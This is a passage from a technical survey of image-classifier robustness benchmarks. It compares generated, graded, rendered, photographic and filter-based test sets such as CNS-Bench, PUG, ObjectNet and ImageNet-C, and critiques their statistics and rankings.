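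Some newer benchmarks select generated images for quality instead of difficulty. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) introduces ContraSense, a set of questions about pictures that contradict common sense. Five experts checked 18,000 generated pairs of images and captions to see whether each picture matched its text. The most common fault was a picture that only partly matched its caption. The final set has 4,698 questions. Selecting for quality can still favour scenes that the generator draws well, but it doesn't lower a model's score by discarding pictures that other models understood.

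Failures can also guide which images to generate next. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), a testing method for cars and space rovers, starts with real images and a rule that the system should follow. One rule is that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. A diffusion model replaces the vehicle in front, and a second model compares the images that lead to a mistake with those that don't. The program then varies the features that seem to matter, such as the vehicle's colour or type, one at a time.

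In the driving example, SeFaR narrowed the failures down to trucks and to vehicles in blue, green or teal, although teal wasn't in the researchers' original list of colours. For images from Mars, a dust storm caused a rock detector to miss large rocks, although the available data contained no dust storms. Because SeFaR uses successful pictures as well as failures, it can connect a mistake to a feature, which isn't possible with a set of mined pictures alone. But it searches where mistakes are most likely, so the number of failures it finds doesn't estimate how often a car would make them on the road.

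## Generated weather and style changes at graded strengths

Most generated benchmarks treat a nuisance shift as either present or absent. An image prompt for a bus either includes snow or omits it, although real snow ranges from a few flakes to a layer that hides the bus. Dünkel and colleagues built CNS-Bench, the Continuous Nuisance Shift Benchmark, to show how accuracy falls between these extremes. One classifier might fail in any snow and another only when snow covers most of the object, but both would fail on a test set that contains only heavy snow. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car company that wants to know how its system's performance declines as conditions worsen.

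ImageNet-C has graded severities, and Dünkel and colleagues wanted the same for realistic changes. *Control+Shift* also describes how to generate datasets with shifts of varying intensity. In its tests, accuracy fell consistently as the intensity grew, even where people could hardly see the change.

### From two prompts to a slider

Comparing images generated from the prompts "a picture of a bus" and "a picture of a bus in heavy snow" gives no intermediate strengths of snow. Dünkel and colleagues tried to produce intermediate strengths by moving gradually from one prompt's vector to the other's. This worked for some classes, but for others the layout changed, the images became unrealistic or the shift didn't grow steadily.

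They instead adapted *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), a method designed for artists who want to adjust attributes such as a person's age in a generated picture. As in ImageNet*, they first used textual inversion to learn a word for each class.

The program then trains a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which is a small correction to the diffusion model's weights. The original weights stay frozen. For a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the correction is

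$$\Delta W = BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 contains a million weights, but a correction with $r = 4$ needs only 8,000 numbers. Gandikota and colleagues found that this restriction also made edits more precise than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Training teaches the corrected model $\theta^*$ to predict noise as if the prompt had asked for more of the concept. In Concept Sliders, the target is

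$$\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \varepsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c, t) + \eta\,\bigl(\varepsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c_+, t) - \varepsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c_-, t)\bigr)$$

where $c$ is the prompt for the object, $c_+$ and $c_-$ describe more and less of the concept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the push. Dünkel and colleagues use two prompts, the class alone and the class in the shift, such as "bus" and "bus in heavy snow". Their published formula has no subtracted term, but they describe the adapter as learning the direction between the two prompts. They train a separate adapter for every pair of class and shift because snow can look different around a bus than around a koala.

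A single number $s$, the scale, then controls the strength of the change:

$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

If a weight is 0.40 and the adapter's correction to it is 0.02, the weight becomes 0.42 at scale $s = 1$ and 0.45 at $s = 2.5$. At $s = 0$, the adapter has no effect. CNS-Bench uses six scales, from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, and starts all six images in a series from the same random noise.

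The program turns the adapter on only for the last 75% of the 100 denoising steps. A diffusion model settles the layout of a picture early, so the first 25 steps fix roughly where the bus stands, and the remaining 75 add the snow. Turning the adapter on from the start would change the layout much more. Scales are therefore comparable only between images made with the same schedule. For a comparison with real weather photographs from the OOD-CV dataset, Dünkel and colleagues kept the adapter on for 85% of the steps and raised $s$ as high as 3.

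### Size and cost

CNS-Bench covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight are styles: cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo. The other six are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm.

The program used 50 starting noises for each class and shift to generate 70,000 series of six images, or 420,000 images in total. A filter then checked for out-of-class images and kept a series only if all six of its images passed. This left 192,168 images (about 46%), with 32,028 at each scale. Because every scale has the same series, a fall in accuracy can't come from a change in which objects are present. But if the strongest snow made a bus unrecognizable, the filter also removed the milder images of that bus, so the benchmark covers only series in which the object stays recognizable at every scale.

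Training the 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 GPU hours, and generating the images took another 350. At the same rate, adapters for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would need about 20,000 GPU hours. Someone who only wants to test a new classifier can use the finished images. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers in about 1,000 GPU hours.

### Failure points

A graded series makes it possible to record where a classifier first goes wrong. Dünkel and colleagues define the failure point of an image as

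$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{\,s : f(X(s)) \neq c\,\}$$

where $X(s)$ is the image at scale $s$, $f$ is the classifier and $c$ is the correct class. Suppose a classifier gives these answers for a toucan in increasing snow:

| Scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | toucan | toucan | toucan | toucan | hornbill | toucan |

The failure point is 2. Since the benchmark has no images between 1.5 and 2, the classifier may already have failed at 1.6. The correct answer at 2.5 counts towards accuracy at that scale but doesn't change the failure point. If all six answers had been right, the failure point would be above 2.5 or not exist.

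Failures accumulate gradually across images as snow gets stronger. In the cartoon style, most failure points fall near $s = 1.5$, so a classifier that looks robust at $s = 1$ can misclassify many more images at the next step. The pattern also depends on the classifier. In the painting style, failures increase gradually for the transformer DeiT3 but jump at $s = 1.5$ for ConvNeXt.

Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the cartoon cluster might come from ImageNet's "comic book" class. A classifier that predicts "comic book" for a cartoon hen describes the picture reasonably, but the benchmark counts the prediction as a failure. Classifiers can predict any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but CNS-Bench uses only 100, and "comic book" isn't one of them. Restricting predictions to those 100 would show how much of the cluster depends on that label. Plush toys could cause a similar problem, since ImageNet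 also has a class for teddy bears.

The adapter could also cause the cluster. If the pictures change little up to $s = 1$ and then suddenly turn into cartoons, most classifiers will fail at about the same scale, even if they would respond gradually to a smoother change.

### Whether equal steps are equally severe

The scale multiplies the adapter's weights evenly, but the picture may not change evenly. Dünkel and colleagues asked people whether they could clearly identify the shift at four of the scales. The table shows their answers alongside the accuracy of a ResNet-50, averaged over all 14 shifts.

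| Scale | Shift clearly visible | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 91% |
| 0.5 | – | 90% |
| 1 | 24% of images | 89% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 85% |
| 2 | 76% | 80% |
| 2.5 | 84% | 72% |

At $s = 1$, people couldn't clearly see the shift in about three quarters of the images, so the 2-point drop is weak evidence of how visible snow affects the network's accuracy. If accuracy didn't fall on images without a clear shift, the drop on the others would be about 8 points at $s = 1$ and 23 at $s = 2.5$. The average curve therefore combines two effects of a higher scale, which makes the shift visible in more images and stronger where it is already visible. In the last step, accuracy falls by 8 points, the most of any step, but the share of images with a clear shift rises by only 8 points, so most of the loss probably comes from images in which the shift was already visible.

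Dünkel and colleagues also measured ΔCLIP, the change in how well an image matches a text that describes the shift. ΔCLIP rose in 73% of the 0.5 steps in scale, which they take as evidence that a larger scale gives a more severe shift. That holds on average, but if the five steps in a series were independent, ΔCLIP would rise at every step in only about a fifth of all series.

Some of these apparent reversals may be measurement errors. Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025) argue in *FreeSliders* that ΔCLIP often disagrees with human perception. They show high-scoring sliders whose images barely change over part of the range and then change abruptly. They also found that the useful range of scales differs between concepts. For a smile, the effect kept growing usefully up to a scale of 8, well outside the −3 to 3 range of the original Concept Sliders tests. Their experiments used other adapters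 and an older Stable Diffusion model, so the numbers don't carry over to CNS-Bench, but a scale of 2 there could likewise produce nearly the full effect of one shift and a mild version of another.

A natural remedy for uneven steps is to measure how much each picture changes and space the scales accordingly. Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UniSlider* on several image-editing sliders. The method works only if the picture keeps changing in one direction. For SliderEdit, which also controls an adapter's strength, the new spacing reduced a measure of uneven steps from 1.20 to 0.87, but reversals in the edit increased by 34%. This happened because the new spacing placed more samples where the picture changed fastest, which was also where it reversed. New spacing alone couldn't remove any real reversals in CNS-Bench, which would need better adapters.

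Evenly spaced steps within each series wouldn't make a given strength of fog comparable with the same strength of cartoon style. Kar and colleagues used SSIM to match their corruptions to ImageNet-C's, while CNS-Bench applies the same six scales to every shift without matching them. DreamSim, a learned measure of visual difference, might work better than SSIM. In a study by Serrano-Lozano and colleagues, its distances correlated at 0.86 with people's judgements of how much an edit had changed a picture, compared with 0.74 for plain pixel differences. A benchmark builder could report accuracy at equal DreamSim distances instead of equal values of $s$.

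As with SSIM, equal visible change wouldn't mean equal severity. Turning a bus into a cartoon changes the whole picture but can leave the bus easy to recognise, while fog can hide it completely. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, define severity by how much visual information people perceive as lost, from none to all. They tested 14 image corruptions and found weaknesses that existing benchmarks had missed. Their definition suits fog and heavy snow better than style changes, because a painting can keep everything a person needs to name the object.

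These problems limit comparisons between shifts more than comparisons between classifiers. Two classifiers tested on snow at $s = 2$ see the same images, so the difference in their accuracy is meaningful whatever the scale represents. But higher failure points on snow than on cartoon style would show that a classifier handles snow better only if the severities of the two shifts were matched. The rCE that Dünkel and colleagues report helps a little, because it compares each model with AlexNet on the same shift.

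The scale also has no physical unit. In geometry-based fog, a known $\beta$ and distances in metres correspond to a specific visibility, such as 60 metres, but $s = 2$ doesn't correspond to a specific rate of snowfall. The car company could use CNS-Bench to see which of two classifiers fails earlier, but not to decide how much snow is too much for its cars.

### How far the images are from ImageNet

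Dünkel and colleagues tested whether the learned class words bring the unshifted images closer to real ones. They generated images of 100 randomly selected classes, once with plain Stable Diffusion and once with the learned words.

| Images | FID to ImageNet | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion with the class name | 33.8 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion with the learned word | 27.1 | 0.74 |

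FID, the measure used earlier for ImageNet-E, comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). A classifier trained on ImageNet, Inception-V3, turns every picture into 2,048 numbers. The program then calculates the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of these numbers for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$), and combines them:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_r + C_g - 2\,(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

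If each picture were described by a single number, this distance would be the squared difference between the two sets' means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. For example, if the real images had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated images had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, the distance would be $3^2 + 2^2 = 13$. It would be 0 for two identical sets.

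The learned words reduced the FID by a fifth, but the remaining 27.1 is hard to interpret. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) explains that the score combines the images' likeness to real ones with their variety, and that it depends on the number of samples and on minor image processing. According to *F?D* (2023), accurate estimates need at least 50,000 images. Dünkel and colleagues generated at most 20,000 with each method, at 200 per class. The small samples probably inflate both scores, so the difference between them is more reliable than either score. An FID between two equally large sets of real photographs would show how much of the 27.1 comes from sample size.

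The accuracy figures are easier to judge because the same study reports that a ResNet-50 scores 80.2% on ImageNet's validation photographs. If the 100 random classes are of average difficulty, the learned words close about half of the 12-point accuracy gap between plain Stable Diffusion images and real photographs.

In the finished benchmark, however, ResNet-50 correctly classifies 91% of the unshifted images, so they are easier for it than ordinary photographs. The filter and the choice of classes probably both contribute. Dünkel and colleagues checked the effect of using 100 classes instead of all 1,000 on snow and cartoons. They found that it overestimates the initial accuracy but gives similar accuracy drops, so the drops are safer to quote than the accuracies.

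Dünkel and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of their images and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R, a collection of real paintings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, but fell by 2 points on ordinary ImageNet. The generated images evidently share useful features with real artworks, though this doesn't show that the two are equally difficult.

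### Changes that come with the shift

The accuracy drop largely excludes artefacts that stay the same at every scale, but it includes those that grow with $s$. If increasing the scale of a snow adapter also blurs a toucan's beak, the resulting mistakes are counted as effects of snow. The image at $s = 0$ doesn't show the blur because the adapter is inactive there. A control like ImageNet-9's same-class backgrounds would use adapters trained for a harmless change, such as a slightly different shade of sky, at the same scales.

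Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases in CLIP's training data can introduce other changes along with the intended one, so a failure can't always be attributed to the intended change. They also acknowledge that differences between generated and real images can bias the results. Gandikota and colleagues had already found that training a slider on a single pair of prompts could change more than the intended attribute. For age edits, they added prompts that named different races so that the adapter would learn to change age without changing race. Dünkel and colleagues describe no such safeguard for CNS-Bench.

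Some of the extra changes are intentional. Dünkel and colleagues trained class-specific adapters partly to capture the confounders that accompany a shift in the real world. A jeep in heavy snow, for example, might also have its headlights on and stand on an empty road. These details make the picture more like a real winter photograph, which helps in predicting accuracy in winter. But testing whether the snow itself caused a mistake requires pictures in which the headlights and the road stay the same.

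## The case for rendered scenes, real photographs and simple filters

Researchers who render a scene from 3D models can control each detail separately, so they can change the weather without also turning on a jeep's headlights. Real photographs offer less control, but they contain no errors from a generative model. Simple filters produce the least realistic changes, though their defenders argue that this may not matter.

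### Rendered scenes

A graphics engine, the software that draws video games, builds each image from 3D models, lights and a virtual camera. A researcher can place an elephant on a road, then in a museum, without changing its pose or size. If a classifier recognises the elephant only on the road, the new surroundings caused the mistake. *PUG* (Bordes and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to defend rendering. Its test images come from Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine, and a spreadsheet records the settings for each image.

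The part of PUG meant for ImageNet classifiers has 88,328 images of 724 3D models, covering 151 ImageNet classes. Each model appears in 122 pictures, and only one factor changes at a time. The background varies in 64 of the pictures, the camera angle in 18 and the object's pose in another 18. The rest vary the object's size, its surface texture or the colour of the light. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the settings of each factor. Swin is a transformer that processes an image in small windows before combining them.

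| Factor varied | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ImageNet photographs) | 81.5 | 84.3 | 83.6 | 72.8 |
| Object turned left or right | 38.0 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| Object tipped forward or back | 23.6 | 21.8 | 35.3 | 29.0 |
| Size | 35.7 | 33.0 | 52.9 | 50.6 |
| Texture | 27.0 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 41.1 |
| Background | 29.5 | 26.6 | 42.0 | 33.0 |
| Light colour | 13.6 | 4.1 | 19.1 | 4.3 |

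ViT-B is slightly more accurate than Swin on photographs but far less accurate on every factor, with a gap of 15 points on backgrounds. Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on any factor. However, their p-values correspond to a comparison of only nine models, and with so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant. The highest they found was 0.61, so a fairly strong relationship could still exist.

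The program rendered the lighting pictures in an opera house and the pose, size and texture pictures on a bare salt flat. The opera house itself may therefore cause many of the errors on the coloured-light pictures, so the table doesn't show that coloured light is the hardest change. Comparing those pictures with the set's white-light pictures from the opera house would isolate the effect of the colour.

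A second PUG dataset tests whether vision-language models can choose the right caption for a picture of one or two animals. The best model named a single animal correctly 78% of the time across ten backgrounds and 94% of the time on the salt flat alone. Bordes and colleagues conclude that such models are not robust to backgrounds. But some of the improvement comes from an easier task, because captions for a single background didn't have to mention it, which cut the choices from 320 to 32.

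#### A 2026 study of viewpoint, material and background

*Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026), a master's thesis, applied the same approach to newer networks. The objects come from ShapeNet, a free library of 3D models, with three models for each of 55 categories. The ordinary pictures show the front of each object, with its original surface, in a plain scene. The others change the viewpoint, material, background or light, or add fog. DINOv2-L, a large network that learned from images without labels, classifies a picture by finding the most similar ImageNet photographs.

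| Change | DINOv2-L | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Seen from behind | 28.1% | 11.3% |
| Seen from above | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| Made of wood | 41.9% | 6.3% |
| Made of glass | 22.5% | 3.1% |
| In a living room | 38.8% | 7.5% |
| Under red light | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| In fog | 45.6% | 19.4% |

The view from above and the glass surface greatly reduce both networks' accuracy, while wood and the living room mainly reduce ResNet-50's. The evidence for fog is much weaker because each row covers 160 pictures, and the apparent gain is only three more correct answers for DINOv2-L and one more for ResNet-50. The objects are also close to the camera, so fog hides the background more than the object.

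Control over the scene doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In a second dataset, Leinberger rendered the objects in plain coloured plastic and reports that DINOv2-L's accuracy fell about 17 points from the 48.1% it reached with the original surfaces. The thesis's breakdown by viewpoint shows 45.2% accuracy for plastic objects seen from the front. The 17-point figure therefore seems to compare original objects seen from the front with plastic ones seen from all five viewpoints. Most of the loss would then come from the viewpoints, and the plastic would account for about 3 points.

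A network could misclassify a tilted truck on a level road because of the truck's pose or because the truck no longer matches the road. To help separate these causes, Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rotated 3D objects in front of photographs. As a control, they then kept the objects upright and rotated the photographs instead, which creates the same mismatch without tilting the object.

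#### The gap between renders and photographs

DINOv2-L scored 81.1% on ImageNet photographs but 43.8% on the ordinary renders. This 37-point drop, which occurred before Leinberger changed anything, was larger than the drop from any of the later changes. Some of it may come from the choice of objects, and some from the look of the renders.

Labels explain a little of it. The program records which 3D model it drew, but someone still has to match that model to an ImageNet class. Eleven of the 160 objects, including sofas and skateboards, have only a placeholder in Leinberger's list of classes, and judging by the percentages, they counted as errors whatever the network predicted. Without them, DINOv2-L would score 47%. They count as errors in every row, so they hardly affect the comparison between glass and wood.

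A correctly labelled picture may also be unrecognisable. Leinberger notes that chairs, tables and dishwashers look nearly alike from above, but doesn't report testing whether people can tell them apart. Bordes and colleagues kept pictures in which something hides the object.

They did check whether the renders themselves caused the errors. A ResNet-101 recognised at least one picture in all but three of the 151 classes, and they took this as a sign that the other failures probably came from the changed factors. This is a very weak test, because a class passes with a single correct picture. Locomotives passed even though the network recognised only 0.31% of them. A stronger test would be to photograph real objects, scan them, and render the scans in the same pose and light.

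The gap matters less for comparing networks if it affects them all similarly. In Leinberger's tests of 28 model set-ups, the ranking on the renders correlated at 0.83 with the ranking on ObjectNet's photographs and at 0.60 with the ranking on ordinary ImageNet. But many of the set-ups are versions of the same few networks, so they provide less evidence than 28 unrelated ones would.

#### The supply of 3D models and the problem of weather

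Bordes and colleagues spent a year collecting their data and chose the 3D models by hand, but covered only 15% of ImageNet's classes. They warn that the quality of the models varies significantly. Leinberger's set has only three bus models, which represent real buses poorly no matter how many images are rendered from them.

Larger libraries help with this. *Objaverse* (Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues, 2022) provides annotated 3D objects and renders each object in a labelled subset from 12 random directions. It compares how often a network recognises a random view with how often it recognises at least one of the 12, and concludes that unusual orientations dramatically reduce accuracy. But 12 attempts raise the second score even if orientation makes no difference. A network with an independent 30% chance of recognising each view would recognise 98.6% of the objects from at least one view ($1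 - 0.7^{12}$).

Weather is harder to add than a new background. Fog can fill the air around an existing 3D model, but snow has to settle on the object and rain has to wet it. PUG's only weather variation is a snowy background, and Bordes and colleagues leave the rest to future work. Leinberger's fog is either on or off. Driving simulators such as CARLA offer control over weather, but they contain streets and traffic instead of the objects in ImageNet.

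### Real photographs

A photograph of a real chair doesn't depend on how well a program imitates chairs, so a classifier that fails on it has failed on the kind of image that matters. However, it is difficult to find out why the classifier failed.

ObjectNet, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues introduced in 2019, is designed to avoid the habits of ordinary photography. People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong, so a classifier can learn to rely on the room. For ObjectNet, workers used a phone app to photograph household objects in assigned backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so a chair may lie on its side on a bathroom floor. It has 50,000 images in 313 classes, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports 18,574 images in the 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet. The licence forbids using the images to tune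 a model, which helps keep them unfamiliar to the models being tested.

The leading classifiers of the time scored about 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticises ObjectNet's builders for measuring this drop on whole scenes with several objects, although each picture has only one correct label. A classifier that answers "pillow" for a chair with a pillow on it may have recognised both objects. The reanalysis argues for testing on the labelled object alone, inside a box drawn around it. Clutter makes classification harder, but ObjectNet was designed to vary three other factors.

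Those three factors also change together, so a mistake on the chair in the bathroom can't be traced to any one of them. *OOWL500* (2021) reduces this problem by using drones to photograph real objects from a fixed series of views. This brings some of the control of a graphics engine to photography, but only for objects that someone can put in front of a drone.

#### OOD-CV: photographs sorted by what is unusual

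In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) looked for photographs with just one unusual feature. They searched the web for phrases such as "motorbike+batman" and discarded pictures with more than one. They sorted the rest by whether the shape, texture, surroundings or weather was unusual. They also separated unusual poses and shapes in an existing photograph collection. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) added occlusion.

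Sorting and labelling 2,632 new photographs took five people more than 650 hours in total, about 15 minutes per photograph, partly because they also marked the position of every object in 3D. The resulting dataset covers ten classes, with about 52 images for each combination of class and nuisance. Zhao and colleagues had to leave out bottles and televisions because they couldn't find enough unusual pictures of them.

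A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs of the ten classes scored 85.2% on similar ones. It lost 16.0 points in unusual weather, 12.0 on unusual shapes and only 6.5 in unusual surroundings. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network doesn't rely much on context, but they cropped each picture to the object before testing the classifier. This removed most of the surroundings but not snow or fog in front of the object. The 6.5-point drop is therefore weak evidence of how the network would perform on full photographs.

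The photographs also show different objects in each condition, so some of the drop in accuracy may occur because the cars photographed in snow are harder to recognize than those photographed in sunshine, regardless of the weather. Careful sorting can reduce such differences but can't remove them, whereas rendering the same car in both conditions can.

#### ImageNet-X: labels for photographs that already exist

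Another option is to explain errors on existing photographs. For *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 training images with three typical examples of its class. They marked what was different, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, occlusion and style. Researchers can then check whether a classifier makes more errors on images with a given factor.

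The typical examples were the pictures that a ResNet-50 recognised with the most confidence, which could have biased the labels towards that network. This seems to be a small problem, since 115 models with higher accuracy recognised 99.4% of the same examples on average.

Such labels can reveal side effects of training that a single average accuracy could hide. According to Leinberger's summary of the results, training with altered colours made networks more robust to colour changes but could make them worse at unusual poses.

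However, labeling a factor in a photograph doesn't change it. If most partly hidden dogs in ImageNet are also small and dark, a high error rate on them may have little to do with their being hidden. Statistical adjustment can help when there are enough pictures of each combination of factors. But labeling doesn't produce more pictures of rare conditions, or any pictures of a class in a snowstorm if nobody took one.

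### Simple filters

The fog filter in ImageNet-C changes a known photograph by a known amount, even if the result looks unrealistic. It needs no 3D model or prompt, and no generator that might redraw the object. Anyone can repeat the change exactly by using the published images or the same random numbers. Researchers can also apply the filter, at any strength, to X-rays or factory pictures, for which there may be no suitable diffusion model.

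Simple filters take far less time than the other methods. At the speed Kar and colleagues measured for ordinary defocus blur, a graphics processor could blur 50,000 small images in under four minutes. PUG's renderer takes about a second per image, or 14 hours for the same number, once the 3D scenes exist. CNS-Bench's generator would take about 42 hours, not counting the time to train its adapters. Labelling 50,000 photographs as thoroughly as Zhao and colleagues did would take 12,500 hours of human work.

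Filtering an image usually doesn't make a correct label wrong, but every filtered copy keeps any mistake in the original label, such as those Guo counted in ImageNet. These mistakes affect clean and filtered images alike, so they distort the drop in accuracy less than they distort the accuracy itself.

The main weakness of filters is that good results on them may not carry over to other changes. Zhao and colleagues tested two training methods known to help against artificial distortions, one based on style transfer and the other on mixing strongly altered copies of an image. Neither helped with unusual shapes or poses. This limits what we can infer from a good ImageNet-C score, though it doesn't prove that filters are misleading about fog or blur.

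Anyone defending filters as a substitute for benchmarks that are harder to build would need to show that if one classifier or training method does better than another on ImageNet-C, it also does better on renders, generated images and sorted photographs. The comparison has to include networks with similar clean accuracy, because a strong modern network will beat AlexNet on almost any test.

ViT-B and Swin would make a good test case because their ImageNet accuracies differ by less than a point, yet Swin scores far higher on PUG. If Swin also scores far higher on ImageNet-C, simple filters would have been enough to choose between them. If ViT-B scores higher, the next step would be to find out which ranking holds on real photographs. Bordes and colleagues compared PUG only with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, which doesn't show whether ImageNet-C ranks the two models the same way.

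Even if filters ranked models exactly as rendered scenes and real photographs do, that would justify using filters only to choose between models. An engineer who wants to know whether a warehouse camera can recognise boxes from above still needs pictures taken or rendered from above.

### The approaches compared

Each approach gives up something that another provides.

| Approach | Label safety | Control of one factor | Adjustable severity | Range of classes | Cost | Visual realism |
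|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filters | High, except at extreme settings | Exact | Yes | Any | Very low | Low |
| Geometry-based corruptions | High, except at extreme settings | Good, with errors at object edges | Yes | Any, if depth estimates are good | Low | Medium |
| Edited photographs | Medium, as edits can alter the object | Medium | Sometimes | Wide | Medium | High when the edit works |
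| Images generated from prompts | Low without checks | Low, with no original to compare | Rarely | Wide | Medium, plus human checks | Medium to high |
| Graded generated images (CNS-Bench) | Medium after filtering | Medium, as other details change too | Yes, in uneven steps | 100 so far | High to build | Medium to high |
| Rendered scenes | High, if the object is visible and correctly named | Exact | Yes, for most factors | 151 in PUG | High to build, low per image | Medium |
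| New or sorted photographs | High | Low in ObjectNet, medium in OOD-CV | No | 113 shared with ImageNet in ObjectNet, 10 in OOD-CV | High | Full |
| Existing photographs with factor labels (ImageNet-X) | As good as the original labels | Low | No | 1,000 | Medium | Full |

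## Whether more realistic corruptions change which models rank highest

A new test set can lower every classifier's accuracy by 20 points without changing which one is best. A change in the order is meaningful only if it is larger than chance would produce, because two equally good classifiers will rarely get the same score on a limited number of images.

Classifiers tested on new sets of ordinary pictures usually score lower but keep the same ranking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a review of what benchmark scores can show, describes several such sets with large drops in accuracy and stable rankings. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), which covers networks that first learned from unlabelled images, accuracy on ImageNet correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, but only at about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches,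 artistic renditions and photographs that fool classifiers. Rankings therefore may not stay stable on images with fog, new backgrounds or generated snow.

### Geometry-based corruptions

Kar and colleagues compared robust classifiers from public leaderboards on ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNet-C and found similar general trends. They had expected this because the two sets partly overlap. Yang and colleagues report results for three networks, which also rank in the same order on both sets.

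The exceptions involve methods that alter the training images to make a network more robust. AugMix mixes several distorted copies of a picture. ANT adds noise from a second network trained to make that noise as harmful as possible. DeepAugment passes pictures through image-processing networks with randomly disturbed weights. On ImageNet-C, ANT has a better mCE than AugMix, but on ImageNet-3DCC the two are about equal. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helps much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC.

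These differences could mislead a developer about how much a method helps, but they produce a tie rather than reverse the order. The order on ImageNet-C is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues report an mCE of 74.7 for AugMix and 76.7 for ANT, which puts AugMix ahead. The two groups may have tested different trained versions of the networks or prepared the images differently. Whatever the cause, it affected the order at least as much as the switch to geometry-based corruptions did.

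Kar and colleagues also tested seven networks that predict surface normals. The networks ranked in the same order under ImageNet-C's filters and 3D Common Corruptions. To check realism, the researchers used After Effects, a professional video-effects program, to add near and far focus to rendered scenes. One network's errors on these images correlated at 0.80 with its errors on the depth-based versions, and less strongly with its errors on ordinary defocus blur. Only the top two of the seven networks changed places on the After Effects images.

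The size of an improvement varied more across test sets than the ranking of the models did. Kar and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet-C's corruptions and trained it further on depth-based blur, camera motion and new lighting. Its error fell by 8% on the filters, 9% on the 3D corruptions and 24% on the After Effects images. The last figure overstates the overall improvement because the After Effects images contain only focus blur, which was part of the extra training. Still, testing only on filters would have identified the better network but underestimated its improvement on realistic blur.

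Kar and colleagues used error correlations to check whether the new corruptions duplicate the old ones. These correlations come from a single network and measure whether the same images are hard under two corruptions, so they are weak evidence about rankings. Networks could rank in the same order under both corruptions even if each made different images hard.

Object detectors' scores can fall sharply on more realistic corruptions while their ranking stays largely the same. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* tested 61 detectors and found that they failed almost completely on depth-based motion blur and fog. But performance on the 3D corruptions as a whole correlated strongly with performance on the ordinary filters. On corruptions where nearly every detector fails, however, the scores give little information about which is best.

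Realism doesn't always make a test harder. Kamann and Rother (2020), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Respect to Common Corruptions*, used almost 400,000 images to test networks that label every pixel. Many of the networks were robust to a realistic blur that models how a lens spreads a point of light. Simpler corruptions were enough to change the ranking in one example with noise and defocus blur, where a modified network outperformed the one that had been best on the clean image.

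### Five versions of ResNet-50

Zhang and colleagues report a larger change in ranking on ImageNet-D. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and four versions trained for robustness with AugMix, ANT, DeepAugment or SIN (training on Stylized-ImageNet). All four beat the ordinary network on ImageNet-C, but none beat it on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues concluded that benchmarks like ImageNet-C don't accurately represent real robustness in their setting.

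Li and colleagues tested the same five kinds of network on ImageNet-E and likewise concluded that existing benchmarks miss weaknesses to changes in an object's size and surroundings. The table shows both sets of results. The ImageNet-E figure is the average accuracy drop over ten edits, in percentage points.

| Training | mCE on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-D | Drop on ImageNet-E |
|---|---|---|---|
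| Ordinary | 81.74 (5th) | 10.22% (1st) | 15.72 (3rd) |
| SIN | 78.45 (4th) | 8.81% (4th) | 16.98 (5th) |
| AugMix | 74.70 (2nd) | 8.75% (5th) | 14.70 (1st) |
| ANT | 76.74 (3rd) | 10.09% (2nd) | 16.23 (4th) |
| DeepAugment | 70.31 (1st) | 9.37% (3rd) | 15.28 (2nd) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between a network's two ranks and $n$ is the number of networks, it is

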